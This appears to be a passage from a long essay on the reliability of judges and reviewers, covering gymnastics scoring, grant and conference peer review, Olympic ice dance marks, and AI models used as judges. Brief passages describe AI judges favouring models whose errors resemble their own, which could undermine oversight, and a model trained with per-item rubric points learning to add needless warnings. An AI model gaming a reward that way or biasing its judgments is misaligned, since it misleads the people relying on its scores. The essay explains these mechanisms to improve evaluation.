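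Gymnastics is further along. According to Allen, Fenton and Parry's *Computerised Gymnastics Judging Scoring*, the international federation began working with the Japanese company Fujitsu in 2017, and their system was first used at the 2019 world championships in Stuttgart. Fujitsu scanned the gymnasts there before the event, and according to NVIDIA, which supplied the processors, the system then measured their speeds, joint angles and skeletal positions in real time.

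The system's use at the 2026 world championships in Rotterdam drew complaints, many about body position in the air. A vault in a layout (a straight body) is worth more than the same vault in a pike (bent at the hips) or a tuck. If officials decide a gymnast bent too much, they credit an easier vault. Ellie Black of Canada and Carlos Yulo of the Philippines had expected credit for their usual vaults, according to *Fujitsu devaluing Body Position* (2026), a post on Gymnastics Coaching.com. The post raises the question of whether the federation should change how much of the flight must be in the required position, since a gymnast has to bend the knees to land.

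Rick McCharles, the coach who edits the site, supports the Fujitsu project. But in *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary* (2026), McCharles writes that the software can't analyze curved body lines, and complains that officials in Rotterdam downgraded positions that had received full credit only weeks earlier. McCharles acknowledges that the software's role in the downgrades is an assumption. Hardy Fink, a veteran judging expert who attended the championships, has since sent the federation a list of concerns and suggested improvements, according to *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2026).

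These accounts come from one coach and include no measurements, so it's hard to tell whether the system misread the vaults or officials enforced the written rule more exactly than before. Stricter enforcement would still be a problem for the athletes. Gymnasts choose their vaults based on how judges have applied a rule in the past, and a mid-season change in the threshold changes the value of a skill they have already trained.

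Human judges made errors in Rotterdam too. In the men's all-around final, Joe Fraser accidentally left out a small required move on floor, for which the judges should have deducted 0.3 points. McCharles points out in *Summing-up Apparatus Finals* (2026) that nobody noticed, and that the deduction would have given the bronze medal to Daniel Marinov instead.

Measuring one part of a performance precisely can also change which part decides the result. The influence of a component on a ranking depends on how much its marks vary, whatever its official weight. Suppose angle deductions have a standard deviation of 1 point across gymnasts, while artistry marks, which cautious judges keep close together, have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two are unrelated, angles account for

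$$\frac{1^2}{1^2 + 0.2^2} = 96\%$$

of the variance in the total. Coaches would then have little reason to spend time on artistry. Before introducing a measurement, an organizer can score past competitions with it and see which athletes would have gained or lost.

### How AI judges use a scale

AI judges have their own thresholds and compressed ranges. The item response study tested seven AI judges on summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and generated images. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all are now at least one generation old. Each judge scored every item under four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The researchers fitted the graded response model with one quality level for each item and separate thresholds for each version.

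They then measured how much of the variance in estimated quality was real rather than uncertainty, and whether a given score covered an equally wide band of quality under all four versions. No judge met the researchers' standard for both measures on every criterion. Results were weakest on a yes-or-no question about whether a reply was understandable, where all seven judges had reliability between 0.34 and 0.53, probably because nearly all the replies were understandable and there was little variation to detect. On images, reliability was 0.80 or higher, but trivial changes to the instructions considerably changed what a score meant.

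On text, the judges' estimates of quality generally rose as the human scores rose, though the correlation between individual scores was only 0.2 to 0.5. On some image tasks, the estimates leveled off or fell as the human scores rose, and the correlations were close to zero. A developer can correct for a judge that ranks items as people do but uses the numbers differently by converting its scores, but this won't help if the judge is responding to something other than what people mean by quality.

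### What detailed rubrics improve

A rubric defines each score or lists the points to check, replacing some of the judge's unstated thresholds and weights with written ones. When the same study tested this on conversations, longer instructions generally made scores less sensitive to small changes in wording, and asking the judge to reason step by step often helped further. With GPT-4o-mini, however, adding the reasoning step to the detailed instructions made scores on all five criteria less stable. The stability measure is noisy because it comes from only four versions of each prompt.

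Detailed instructions did little to help the judges tell good replies from bad ones. With the reasoning step included, reliability rose for all seven judges on understandability but fell for six of them on whether a reply used the facts it had been given. A finer scale made more difference. Moving from three points to five raised reliability to 0.90–0.95 on the three criteria tested, but seven points brought no consistent further gain.

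None of these experiments measured whether the rubric made the judge agree more with human experts. A rubric should improve agreement when the judge and the experts see the same strengths and weaknesses but weight them differently. It won't help if the judge can't tell whether a medical answer is correct, and it will reduce agreement if the rubric leaves out something that experts care about. Pier's reviewers had shared instructions and still used the scale in their own ways, which is a reason not to expect too much from a rubric.

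To find out whether a rubric helps, a developer can run the judge with both a short prompt and the full rubric on a few hundred answers that experts have already scored. These must be different from the answers the developer looked at while writing the rubric. It also helps if experts fill in the rubric item by item. If the judge matches them on each item but not on the overall score, the rubric has the wrong items or weights. If it doesn't match them on the items, more detailed instructions may help, but the developer may need a better model.

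Rubrics for AI judges also carry the risk that gymnastics coaches complain about, because yes-or-no items favor what is easy to check, such as whether an answer includes a warning, over what is harder to check, such as whether the explanation is clear. A model that gets a point for each warning in training will learn to add warnings.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Pairwise judging avoids thresholds because the judge only decides which answer seems better. The table again uses judges A and B and the answers of quality 0.8 and 0.2, under the assumption that a judge's impression of each answer is equally noisy whether the judge scores the answers separately or compares them.

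| Method | Better answer ahead | Tie | Worse answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A scores both | 52% | 30% | 18% |
| Judge B scores both | 35% | 55% | 11% |
| B scores the better answer, A the worse | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| Either judge compares them | 69% | none | 31% |

If ties count as half a win, the better answer wins 67% of the time when judge A scores both, so comparing the answers directly adds only 2 percentage points. The gain is 7 points for judge B, whose narrow range of scores produces many ties, and 27 points when the two scores come from different judges. Comparison is therefore most useful when judges use the scale differently or give most answers one of a few scores. This may partly explain why the models in *The Coin Flip Judge?* picked winners between answers they scored almost equally.

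A comparison is still open to position bias and the halo effect, and two judges who weight the criteria differently will pick different winners. It also doesn't show whether either answer is any good, so a developer who needs to know whether a medical answer is safe to give a patient has to score it against a standard. Comparisons also take more calls. Scoring 100 answers takes 100 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 9,900.

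A compromise is to compare each answer with a few reference answers whose quality experts have already agreed on. Comparing 100 answers with five references each, in both orders, takes 1,000 calls. The references serve as thresholds and are the same for every judge.

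## Disagreement between judges and what combining them repairs

### Where reviewers' disagreement comes from

Two judges who use a scale in the same way can still disagree about an item. The usual remedy is to average several scores, but how well this works depends on why the judges disagree. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) looked for sources of disagreement in 134,991 reviews of 28,573 grant applications to four Norwegian funders: the Research Council of Norway, the Norwegian Cancer Society, and two foundations, Dam and the Kavli Trust. They fixed their questions and methods before running the analysis. Reviewers had scored the applications from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). After exclusions, mostly of applications without two comparable reviews, 89,284 reviews remained.

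A single review had an ICC between 0.18 (Dam) and 0.29 (the Cancer Society). Averaging all the reviews of an application, usually three to five, raised the ICC to between 0.50 and 0.65.

Hesselberg and colleagues then measured how far each score lay from the average score for its application:

$$\text{disagreement} = |\text{score} - \text{average score for the application}|$$

If three reviewers give an application a 4, a 5 and a 6, their distances from the group's central score, 5, are 1, 0 and 1. The mean distance was 0.57 points. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variance in these distances. Differences between applications accounted for 24.1%, because some applications divide almost any group of reviewers. Another 55.2% was a mixture of reviewers' reactions to particular applications and their passing moods. Differences between funders accounted for 17.0%,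 but this share fell to 0.5% without the Kavli Trust, which had only twelve reviewers.

The 3.1% means that few reviewers are habitually further from their colleagues than others are. It doesn't measure the effect of harshness, because a reviewer who always scores one point low is as far from colleagues as one who always scores one point high. When the researchers measured that effect separately, by rescaling the scores to remove every reviewer's leniency or strictness, disagreement fell by 0.009 points, or about 1.5%.

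Correcting for leniency would have done almost nothing for the Norwegian funders, but it seems to help more with AI judges. In Sunkavalli's experiment, in which 12 AI judges scored Brazilian student essays, the judging accounted for 38.8% of the variance, and differences in harshness made up 16.7 of those percentage points. Removing these differences would shrink the typical error by about a quarter. The correction is easy for a developer to make when all the judges score the same items.

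Hesselberg and colleagues also made 15 predictions about which factors would be associated with more or less disagreement. Four held up, seven showed no clear effect, and four had significant results in the opposite direction. Most of the effects were tiny. Panels whose members were all of one gender disagreed about 2% less than evenly mixed ones, and reviewers with more responsibility for an application disagreed about 6% less. Surprisingly, the largest effect was that reviewers chosen by funders for their subject expertise disagreed 15% more than others. Specialists may notice problems on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the most complex applications. Because the funders didn't assign reviewers at random, we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

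### Poor agreement or similar applications

Dam had the lowest ICC of the four funders, but its reviewers also disagreed the least, by 0.54 points on average. Kavli's reviewers disagreed the most, by 1.00 point, yet had a higher ICC of 0.26. Dam's ICC was lower because its applications were much more alike, which left its reviewers smaller differences to detect. Based on the published spread of the scores, the applications differed by about 0.4 points at Dam and 0.8 at Kavli, while the error in a single review had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points at Dam and 1.4 at Kavli.

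Reviews for the European Union's Marie Curie grants, which pay for researchers' training and mobility, give the opposite impression. Three reviewers each score a proposal from 0 to 100 and then meet to agree on a consensus score. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) examined 24,897 proposals and reported good agreement. For the median proposal, the three scores lay an average of 5.4 points from their mean. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.67.

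That ICC is about twice as high as the figures for other funders, probably because it describes the average of three reviewers. Distances of this size imply an error of nearly 10 points in a single score. For a single reviewer's score to have an ICC of 0.67, the proposals' true scores would need a standard deviation of about 14 points, but the standard deviation of the final scores was only 11. An ICC of 0.67 for three reviewers corresponds to about 0.40 for one, close to the 0.34 and 0.37 that Erosheva and colleagues found in the United States. Marie Curie reviewers seem to agree a little more than most, and the gaps between their scores are small partly because the scores cluster around 80.

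A larger follow-up, *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* (Pina, Buljan and colleagues, 2021), covered more than 75,000 proposals. Among those from 2014 to 2018, all three reviewers were within 10 points of one another on 25% of proposals. On 12%, every pair was more than 10 points apart. The EU funds only about 15% of individual fellowship proposals, so gaps like these can easily affect which ones are funded.

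Erosheva and colleagues argue that agreement between reviewers can vanish when applications span a narrow range of quality, as it did among the best 70% in their data. At the lower end, agreement vanished only when the set was narrowed to about the bottom 45%, which means that reviewers were better at telling bad applications apart than good ones.

The argument is sound, but this demonstration probably exaggerates the effect. Erosheva and colleagues picked the best applications using the same scores that they then tested for agreement. An application with one bad score could get into the top group only if its other scores were very good, so the selection made the scores within an application look inconsistent. The mock review that found zero agreement did not have this problem, because NIH had chosen its 25 applications using other reviewers' scores. If quality and errors follow bell curves,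 choosing the top 18% that way would lower an ICC of 0.34 to between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on how well the funding decisions tracked quality. The mock review's margin of error reached 0.14, so a narrow range could explain most, but perhaps not all, of the missing agreement.

Because of this problem, Erosheva and colleagues mention that researchers could replace the ICC with the size of the error in points, which Hodgson reported for wine.

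### When disagreement is useful

Suppose a biologist gives a proposal a 2 on NIH's scale because the idea is important, and a statistician gives it a 5 because the trial is too small. Both may be right, and a panel whose members always agreed would probably have missed one of these points. This is why many funders choose reviewers from different fields.

An organizer can ask a second statistician to score the proposal to find out whether a gap like this reflects expertise or error. If statisticians agree with one another and so do biologists, the two groups are seeing different things, and the gap between their scores is useful information about the proposal. If the second statistician gives the proposal a 2, the first one's 5 was more likely a personal reaction.

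Even useful disagreement does harm when chance determines who reviews each proposal. If every proposal goes to one biologist and one statistician, all applicants face the same two kinds of scrutiny. If each proposal goes to two reviewers drawn from a mixed pool, some applicants get two biologists and others two statisticians, so the difference in expertise makes their results depend partly on luck. Hesselberg and colleagues similarly argue that a process is unreliable if a plausible change of reviewers would reverse the decision, however good each reviewer's reasons were.

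Averaging is also a poor way to use expertise because it can hide a serious flaw that only one expert noticed. If that expert gives a proposal a 2 and another gives it a 5, the average is 3.5, which could equally describe a mediocre proposal with no serious flaw. It's better to keep the two scores separate and read the reasons whenever they are far apart. A developer with one AI judge that checks facts and another that rates clarity should do the same and send every answer to both.

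### How many judges it takes

When disagreement between judges really is error, averaging their scores makes the result more reliable, but each added judge helps less than the one before. The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula for this gain in 1910, and it follows from the definition of the ICC.

Let the variance of one judge's scores be 1. If $\rho$ is the ICC of one judge, then $\rho$ is the part due to the items and $1 - \rho$ is the part due to error. Now average the scores of $n$ judges. Differences between items stay the same, because every judge on the panel is scoring the same item. The errors partly cancel. If they are independent, the variance of their sum is $n(1 - \rho)$, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $(1 - \rho)/n$. The reliability of the average is therefore

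$$R_n = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1 - \rho)/n} = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of judges needed to reach a target reliability $R$:

$$n = \frac{R(1 - \rho)}{\rho(1 - R)}$$

For a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good", the formula becomes $n = 3(1 - \rho)/\rho$. Hesselberg and colleagues cite single-reviewer ICCs of 0.17 to 0.37 from an early study at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 from the Austrian Science Fund. With an ICC of 0.17, the funder needs 3 × 0.83 / 0.17 = 14.6, or 15 reviewers. With 0.26 it needs 9 (8.5 rounded up), and with 0.37 it needs 6 (5.1 rounded up).

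| ICC of one judge | Average of 3 | Average of 6 | Average of 12 | Judges needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 15 |
| 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 9 |
| 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 6 |

The Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers for each application, about two to three times as many as they use. Few funders could afford that. AI judges are cheap enough to make 15 scores per item practical, but the formula assumes that judges' errors are independent, and the errors of AI judges often are not.

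### What averaging cannot remove

If every judge on a panel overrates long answers, the average overrates them too. Let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges, and suppose that each judge's error has the same variance $V$. The variance of the sum now includes a term for every pair of judges, so the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{nV + n(n - 1)rV}{n^2} = V \times \frac{1 + (n - 1)r}{n}$$

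With independent errors, it would be $V$ divided by the number of judges. The panel is therefore only as good as a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)r}$$

Nine judges whose errors correlate at $r = 0.5$ are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 judges with independent errors, so two independent judges would be better than the nine. Adding more judges with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is 2 in this case.

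The Spearman-Brown formula does not distinguish errors that judges share from true quality. Suppose true quality contributes 4 units of variance to each judge's scores, an error common to all the judges contributes 3, and each judge's own error contributes another 3. Two judges' errors then correlate at 3/6 = 0.5. Because the judges agree about both the quality and the common error, the ICC is (4 + 3)/10 = 0.7 for one judge and 0.95 for the average of nine. But quality accounts for only 4 of the 7.33 units of variance in that average, or 55%, compared with 40% for a single judge.

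### Many runs of one model or several models

The cheapest panel is one AI model that scores each item several times. Sunkavalli's figures show how little this achieves. When the same model scores an essay twice, its harshness (16.7) and its reaction to the essay (14.3) are the same both times, and only the variation between runs (7.8) is new. The errors of the two runs therefore correlate at

$$\frac{16.7 + 14.3}{16.7 + 14.3 + 7.8} = 0.80$$

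Ten runs at this correlation count as 1.2 judges, and no number of runs could count as more than 1.25.

Using different models also averages out the biases that differ between them. By the same figures, the average of 12 different models would have a twelfth of the error variance of one model. This holds only if the average of all possible AI judges is the right answer, and comparing the judges with one another can't test that assumption.

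To measure shared errors, researchers need questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of leaderboard questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

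Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They calculated how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, and found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved. AI judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, a broader form of the self-preference described earlier.

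Some of this overlap comes from the tests rather than the models. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will seem to share an error, and as models improve, such cases will make up a larger share of their remaining "errors". One wrong option may also seem more plausible than the others to both people and models. The models in both studies are now old, and the 60% can't be used as the correlation in the formula for effective judges. Still, both studies found the same trend toward similarity, which is a reason not to assume that judges from three companies are independent.

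A majority vote improves accuracy less when judges share errors. Suppose each judge picks the better answer 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of nine 98%. Now suppose half of each judge's errors come from a feature that misleads every judge at once, such as a confident tone, and the rest are independent. A majority of three is then right 87% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. Adding more judges cannot raise accuracy above 90%, because the shared errors make every judge wrong in the same 10% of cases.

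Developers can measure the correlation between their own judges' errors on a few hundred items that experts have scored. Subtracting the experts' score from each judge's score and correlating the differences gives too high a figure, because both differences contain the experts' own error. Splitting the experts into two groups, and comparing one judge with the first group and the other judge with the second, keeps the experts' separate errors out of the covariance of the differences. The covariance between one judge's differences from the two groups gives the variance of that judge's error.

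With those numbers, a developer can choose judges for their independence as well as their accuracy. An equally weighted average of judges can be less accurate than the best judge alone. If two judges have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, their average has an error variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. Giving the better judge four times the weight lowers the variance to 0.8. The most valuable addition to a panel of similar models may be something other than a language model, such as a person or a program that runs the code.

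### Mean, median and trimmed mean

An organizer also has to decide how to handle a score far from the others. Suppose five wine jurors give a wine 84, 85, 86, 87 and 98. The mean is 88, which is 2.5 points higher than it would be without the last juror. The median, or middle score, is 86 and would be the same if the last juror had given 88. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, which also gives 86.

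If judges' errors follow a bell curve, the mean is more precise than the median or the trimmed mean. With nine judges, the median's typical error is about 22% larger than the mean's because the median makes little use of most of the scores. Trimming one score from each end before averaging increases the error only slightly. When a few scores are wildly wrong, because a juror cheated or an AI judge misread the format, the median and trimmed mean are safer.

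Both methods limit the influence of an outlying score, whether it comes from cheating or from insight. If two reviewers give a paper an 8 and the third gives it a 1 after discovering that the data are invented, the median is still 8. Neither method helps against a bias that most of the panel shares. If six of nine AI judges favor long answers, the median judge also favors them.

### The 2026 Olympic ice dance final

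The ice dance event at the 2026 Winter Olympics shows how much the choice of method can matter. Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France beat Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States by 1.43 points in total. This margin comes from the official marks; news reports gave different ones. The ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026) lists the free dance scores as 135.64 to 134.67, and the ISU's sheet for the rhythm dance, two days earlier, lists 90.18 to 89.72.

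AP reported that the French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, had favored the French couple by nearly eight points in the free dance. The sheets list the judges only by number, but Judge 1 fits that description. Judge 1's marks convert to about 137.5 points for the French and 129.7 for the Americans, a gap of 7.7. By the same calculation, five of the nine judges had the Americans ahead, one by only about 0.02 points.

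The ISU trims the highest and lowest scores to limit the effect of an extreme judge. For the French couple's first element, a set of fast traveling turns, the nine judges gave 3, 2, 3, 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Dropping the 0 and one of the 4s leaves an average of 2.71, which the ISU converts into points.

Trimming did not limit Judge 1's influence, because few of Judge 1's marks stood out by themselves. For composition, Judge 1 gave the French 10.00, as did Judge 6, and the Americans 9.50, as did three other judges. The gap came from small preferences on many lines of the score sheet, nearly all for the French. Without Judge 1, and with the same trimming applied to the other eight judges, the Americans would have won the free dance by about 0.09 points instead of losing it by 0.97. Removing Judge 1 would therefore have changed the result by 1.06 points with trimming, but by only 0.88 with a plain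 average of all the marks.

AP also reported that the Americans would have won gold without the French judge's scores. Removing Judge 1's marks from only the free dance still leaves the French ahead overall by about 0.4 points because of their lead in the rhythm dance. If Dabouis's rhythm dance marks are removed too, the result depends on which marks those were. If they were Judge 5's, which had the French ahead by the widest margin (5.7 points), the Americans win gold by about 0.5. If they were Judge 1's, the French keep it by about 0.1.

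The table applies four rules to the same marks from all nine judges.

| Rule, applied to both dances | Winner and margin |
|---|---|
| Drop the top and bottom mark on each line (the ISU's rule) | French by 1.43 |
| Average all nine marks | French by 0.97 |
| Drop the judge who most favored each couple | French by 0.57 |
| Take the median mark on each line | Americans by 1.31 |

The median gives such a different result because execution marks are whole numbers. If five judges give a 5 and four give a 4, the median is 5, the same as if all nine had given a 5. Small majorities for the Americans on several lines therefore counted as much as unanimous marks would have. Because medians have this weakness on coarse scales, the result isn't evidence that the Americans skated better.

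The ISU defended the result, saying, according to AP, that a range of scores is normal, that it has mechanisms to reduce the effect, and that it had "full confidence in the scores given". The first claim is reasonable. The nine judges' gaps between the French and American scores in the free dance ran from 7.7 points in favor of the French to 4.1 in favor of the Americans, with a standard deviation of 3.8. With that much spread, the most pro-French of nine judges would typically favor the French by about 6.4 points by chance, so 7.7 is not proof of bias, even though judges are known to favor compatriots. AP mentions that Dabouis had placed the French only narrowly behind the Americans at an event in December despite a fall, but a longer record would be better evidence than two events.

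The claim about mechanisms is weaker, because trimming each line doesn't catch a judge who leans slightly the same way on most lines. The size of the panel's error is a bigger problem. The judges' gaps have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so the average across nine judges is uncertain by about 3.8 / √9 = 1.3 points, more than the 0.97 by which the French won the free dance. Nine different judges could easily have reversed that result, even if none of them favored either team.

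### Panels that talk to each other

Many panels discuss an item before they settle on a score. In the Marie Curie reviews, discussion changed the scores very little. Pina, Buljan and colleagues found that the consensus score was within 2 points of the reviewers' average for half of the proposals and within 10 points for 96%. Moving the meetings online made no clear difference either. The EU could have averaged the scores for most proposals and held meetings only for those where reviewers were far apart.

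The NIH-style panels that Carnes and Pier described changed their scores much more, and agreement within each panel rose sharply. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) used the same experiment to test whether discussion also brought different panels' scores closer together. They assigned 42 experienced reviewers to four panels, which drew on one pool of 25 cancer research applications. Three reviewers in each panel scored an application beforehand, and the panel then discussed the half with the better scores.

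Discussion cut the gap between the highest and lowest of a panel's three scores from about 1.9 points to between 0.7 and 1.1, but the gap between panels grew. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the panels' average scores were 0.71 points apart before discussion and 1.31 afterward. Three panels gave one application final scores of 20, 29 and 50, on a scale where 10 is best and 90 is worst.

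The transcripts include an example of how this happens. Three reviewers had each announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that their concerns were serious and that 4 was a very high score. One reviewer changed to a 5, the less favorable score, and the other two followed at once. The 5 may have been more accurate, but after the remark the panel had, in effect, one opinion instead of three, and a different chair might have said nothing.

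The formula for effective judges predicts a result like this. If three reviewers err independently, their average has 58% of a single reviewer's error. If discussion leads them all to the same opinion, their average has as much error as a single reviewer. Differences between panels should then grow by a factor of about 1.7, and the observed factor was 1.8.

The match is partly luck, because the sample is small and the comparison isn't quite fair. Applications were discussed only if their early scores were good, so the panels' early scores for them had to be fairly close. Later scores had no such limit and would have spread out somewhat even if reviewers hadn't influenced each other. Pier and colleagues also report that agreement between panels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.23 to −0.05, but the first figure covers all 25 applications and the second only those that panels discussed.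 For the discussed applications alone, alpha was already −0.01 before discussion. The safer conclusion is that discussion did not make the panels agree more. That fits a Finnish experiment they cite, in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion didn't make the scores more reliable.

Developers sometimes have AI judges confer by showing each model the others' verdicts and arguments and asking it to reconsider. The judges then tend to agree more, but this isn't evidence that they are right. If conferring raises the correlation between nine judges' errors from 0.5 to 0.9, the panel becomes equivalent to 1.1 independent judges, down from 1.8. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li separated the effects of debate and voting on seven benchmarks and found that a simple majority vote produced most of the improvement usually credited to debate. Those benchmarks tested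 question answering, so the result may not fully apply to judging.

Conferring should help when one judge finds something the others can check, such as an arithmetic error or a reference that doesn't exist. A developer can keep that benefit by recording every judge's score first, then sharing the specific findings without the scores and having each judge score again separately. The first scores can still be used to measure error.

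A developer can test whether conferring helps by having two panels with no models in common score the same items before and after conferring, then checking whether the panels' final scores are closer to each other than the averages of their first scores were. Funders can rarely afford this test with people. With AI judges, it takes only a few more calls per item, though two panels of similar models may still agree on the same mistake.

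## Whether the same winners would be chosen again

A winery cares about the difference between 88 and 89 points mainly because 88 earns a silver medal and 89 a gold. Medals, grants and acceptances are all decisions based on scores, and the most direct way to find out how much those decisions depend on luck is to repeat the whole process with different judges.

### Second reviews of 150 grant proposals

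Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published an early test of this kind in 1981. They sent 150 proposals to new reviewers, about four per proposal. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had recently funded 25 of these proposals and rejected 25 in each of three fields. The new average ratings correlated with NSF's at 0.60 to 0.66. The researchers reported that the new reviews would have reversed NSF's decision in 25% of cases, compared with 50% for coin tosses. They concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on merit and half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

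Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that nobody had made a second set of decisions. Cole and colleagues had ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, by the old and the new ratings, and counted a reversal whenever a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Harnad argued that this count only restates the correlations in a more dramatic form. The arithmetic supports that. If two sets of ratings follow bell curves and correlate at $r$, the share of proposals that land in different halves is

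$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

which is 27% to 30% for the correlations in the study.

Harnad also objected that half of the sample had won funding, while NSF had funded only 36% to 41% of new proposals in these fields in 1975. He added that NSF's program directors also read the reviewers' comments, and in economics they consulted a panel, which the second round left out. Harnad proposed using more reviewers, but the gain would be modest. Doubling the number of reviewers from four to eight would raise a correlation of 0.62 to 0.77, and 22% of proposals would still move between the top and bottom halves, down from 29%.

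### Two committees for the same papers

As program chairs of NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two independent committees review them and make real decisions (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The process was complete for 166 papers.

| | Committee 2 accepted | Committee 2 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepted | 22 | 21 | 43 |
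| Committee 1 rejected | 22 | 101 | 123 |
| Total | 44 | 122 | 166 |

The committees disagreed on 21 + 22 = 43 of the 166 papers, or 26%. But Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 had accepted, or 49%. The first figure is lower because it counts the 101 papers that both committees rejected as agreement, and the second leaves them out. Every split decision costs one committee a winner, so averaged over the two committees,

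$$\text{share of winners that change} = \frac{\text{share of decisions that differ}}{2 \times \text{acceptance rate}}$$

In 2014 this was 0.259 / (2 × 0.262) = 49%. If a conference accepted only 5% of papers, its two committees could disagree on at most 10% of papers, even if they accepted none of the same ones.

The 49% is imprecise because so few papers were accepted, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate a range of 36% to 62%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, after annual submissions had grown more than fivefold. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, and 50.6% of the winners would have changed, so there was no sign that growth had made decisions less consistent.

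The 23.0% disagreement rate from the 2021 experiment counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews as agreements. Huang (2026) calculates in *The Review Lottery* that the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers. However, for 50 papers, authors replied only to the reviewers who had given the higher scores, which probably created some disagreement that the committees weren't responsible for.

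### How the cutoff affects the overlap

The correlation between two committees' average scores and the acceptance rate are enough to predict roughly how many winners will change. Suppose we measure each committee's scores in standard deviations from its own average. If the scores follow bell curves and correlate at $r$, then

$$\text{second score} = r \times \text{first score} + \text{error}$$

and the error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$. In 2021 the correlation was 0.586, and accepting 22.7% of papers requires a cutoff of 0.75. Consider a paper that the first committee scores at 1.5, in its top 7%. The second committee will score it at 0.88 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.81, so its chance of acceptance is only 56%. If the committees accepted just 3.1%, the cutoff would be 1.87, and even a paper that the first committee scored at 2.2 would have only a 24% chance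 with the second.

Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated what would have happened at other acceptance rates. For the lowest rate, they counted as accepted only the papers a committee chose for oral or spotlight presentations, the conference's highlights. For the other two, they used area chairs' notes on which decisions could go the other way. The table compares their results with those of the simple model and a lottery.

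| Acceptance rate | Decisions that differed | Winners that changed | Model's prediction for winners | Lottery's result for winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 5.8% | 89% | 74% | 97% |
| 16.0% | 20.3% | 63% | 55% | 84% |
| 22.7% | 23.0% | 51% | 49% | 77% |
| 34.4% | 29.4% | 43% | 40% | 66% |

As the acceptance rate falls, the committees disagree on fewer decisions, but a larger share of the winners changes. The model predicts agreement well at the actual acceptance rate but overestimates it for the highlights. The committees chose 29 and 25 highlights and had 3 in common, while the model predicts 7. Even if the model were right, chance would produce an overlap of 3 or fewer about 8% of the time. The committees also chose highlights partly for their broad interest, which reviewers' scores don't fully reflect.

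A more detailed simulation of the 2014 conference by Cortes and Lawrence predicted that only about 38% of winners would change. They had estimated that, after correcting for harshness, half of the variance in a reviewer's score was shared with the paper's other reviewers. That implies a correlation of 0.75 between the average scores of two groups of three reviewers, but the actual correlation was 0.55. With 0.55, the simple model predicts that 48% of winners would change, which is almost exactly what happened. A likely reason the actual correlation was lower is that discussion raises agreement only within a committee, as it did in the NIH-style panels.

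### Whether reversals near the cutoff matter

Defenders of peer review often reply that reversals mostly affect papers near the cutoff, which are so similar that it hardly matters which ones get in. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs about the papers on which the committees had split, the chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers, stood by the first decision in 45% and said the other committee was right in 7%. Leaving out the splits where a chair had marked the decision as close lowers disagreement from 23.0% to 16.0%, so by that measure close calls explain about 30% of the reversals.

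The highlights are a harder test, because a paper that one committee wants to showcase should be far above the cutoff. The other committee accepted all six papers chosen for oral presentations but rejected 26 of the 48 chosen as spotlights. Overall, it rejected 48% of the highlights, only slightly less than the 51% of ordinary acceptances it rejected.

The simple model helps separate the harm to the conference from the harm to authors. In the model, a paper's quality is the average score that all possible reviewers would give it. With the 2021 correlation and acceptance rate, papers that both committees accept average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, and papers that both reject average 0.45 below it. Papers on which the committees split average 0.62 above it, not far from the 0.75 that a perfect committee would require. But the split papers' quality has a standard deviation of about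 0.6, so many of them aren't close calls.

Half of the winners would change on a rerun, but a single committee still achieves about three-quarters of the possible gain in quality. The papers it accepts have an average quality of 1.02, compared with 1.33 for a perfect committee and 0 for a lottery. Luck matters much more for a single author than for the conference as a whole, so Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging researchers, especially young ones, by how many papers they have had at top conferences.

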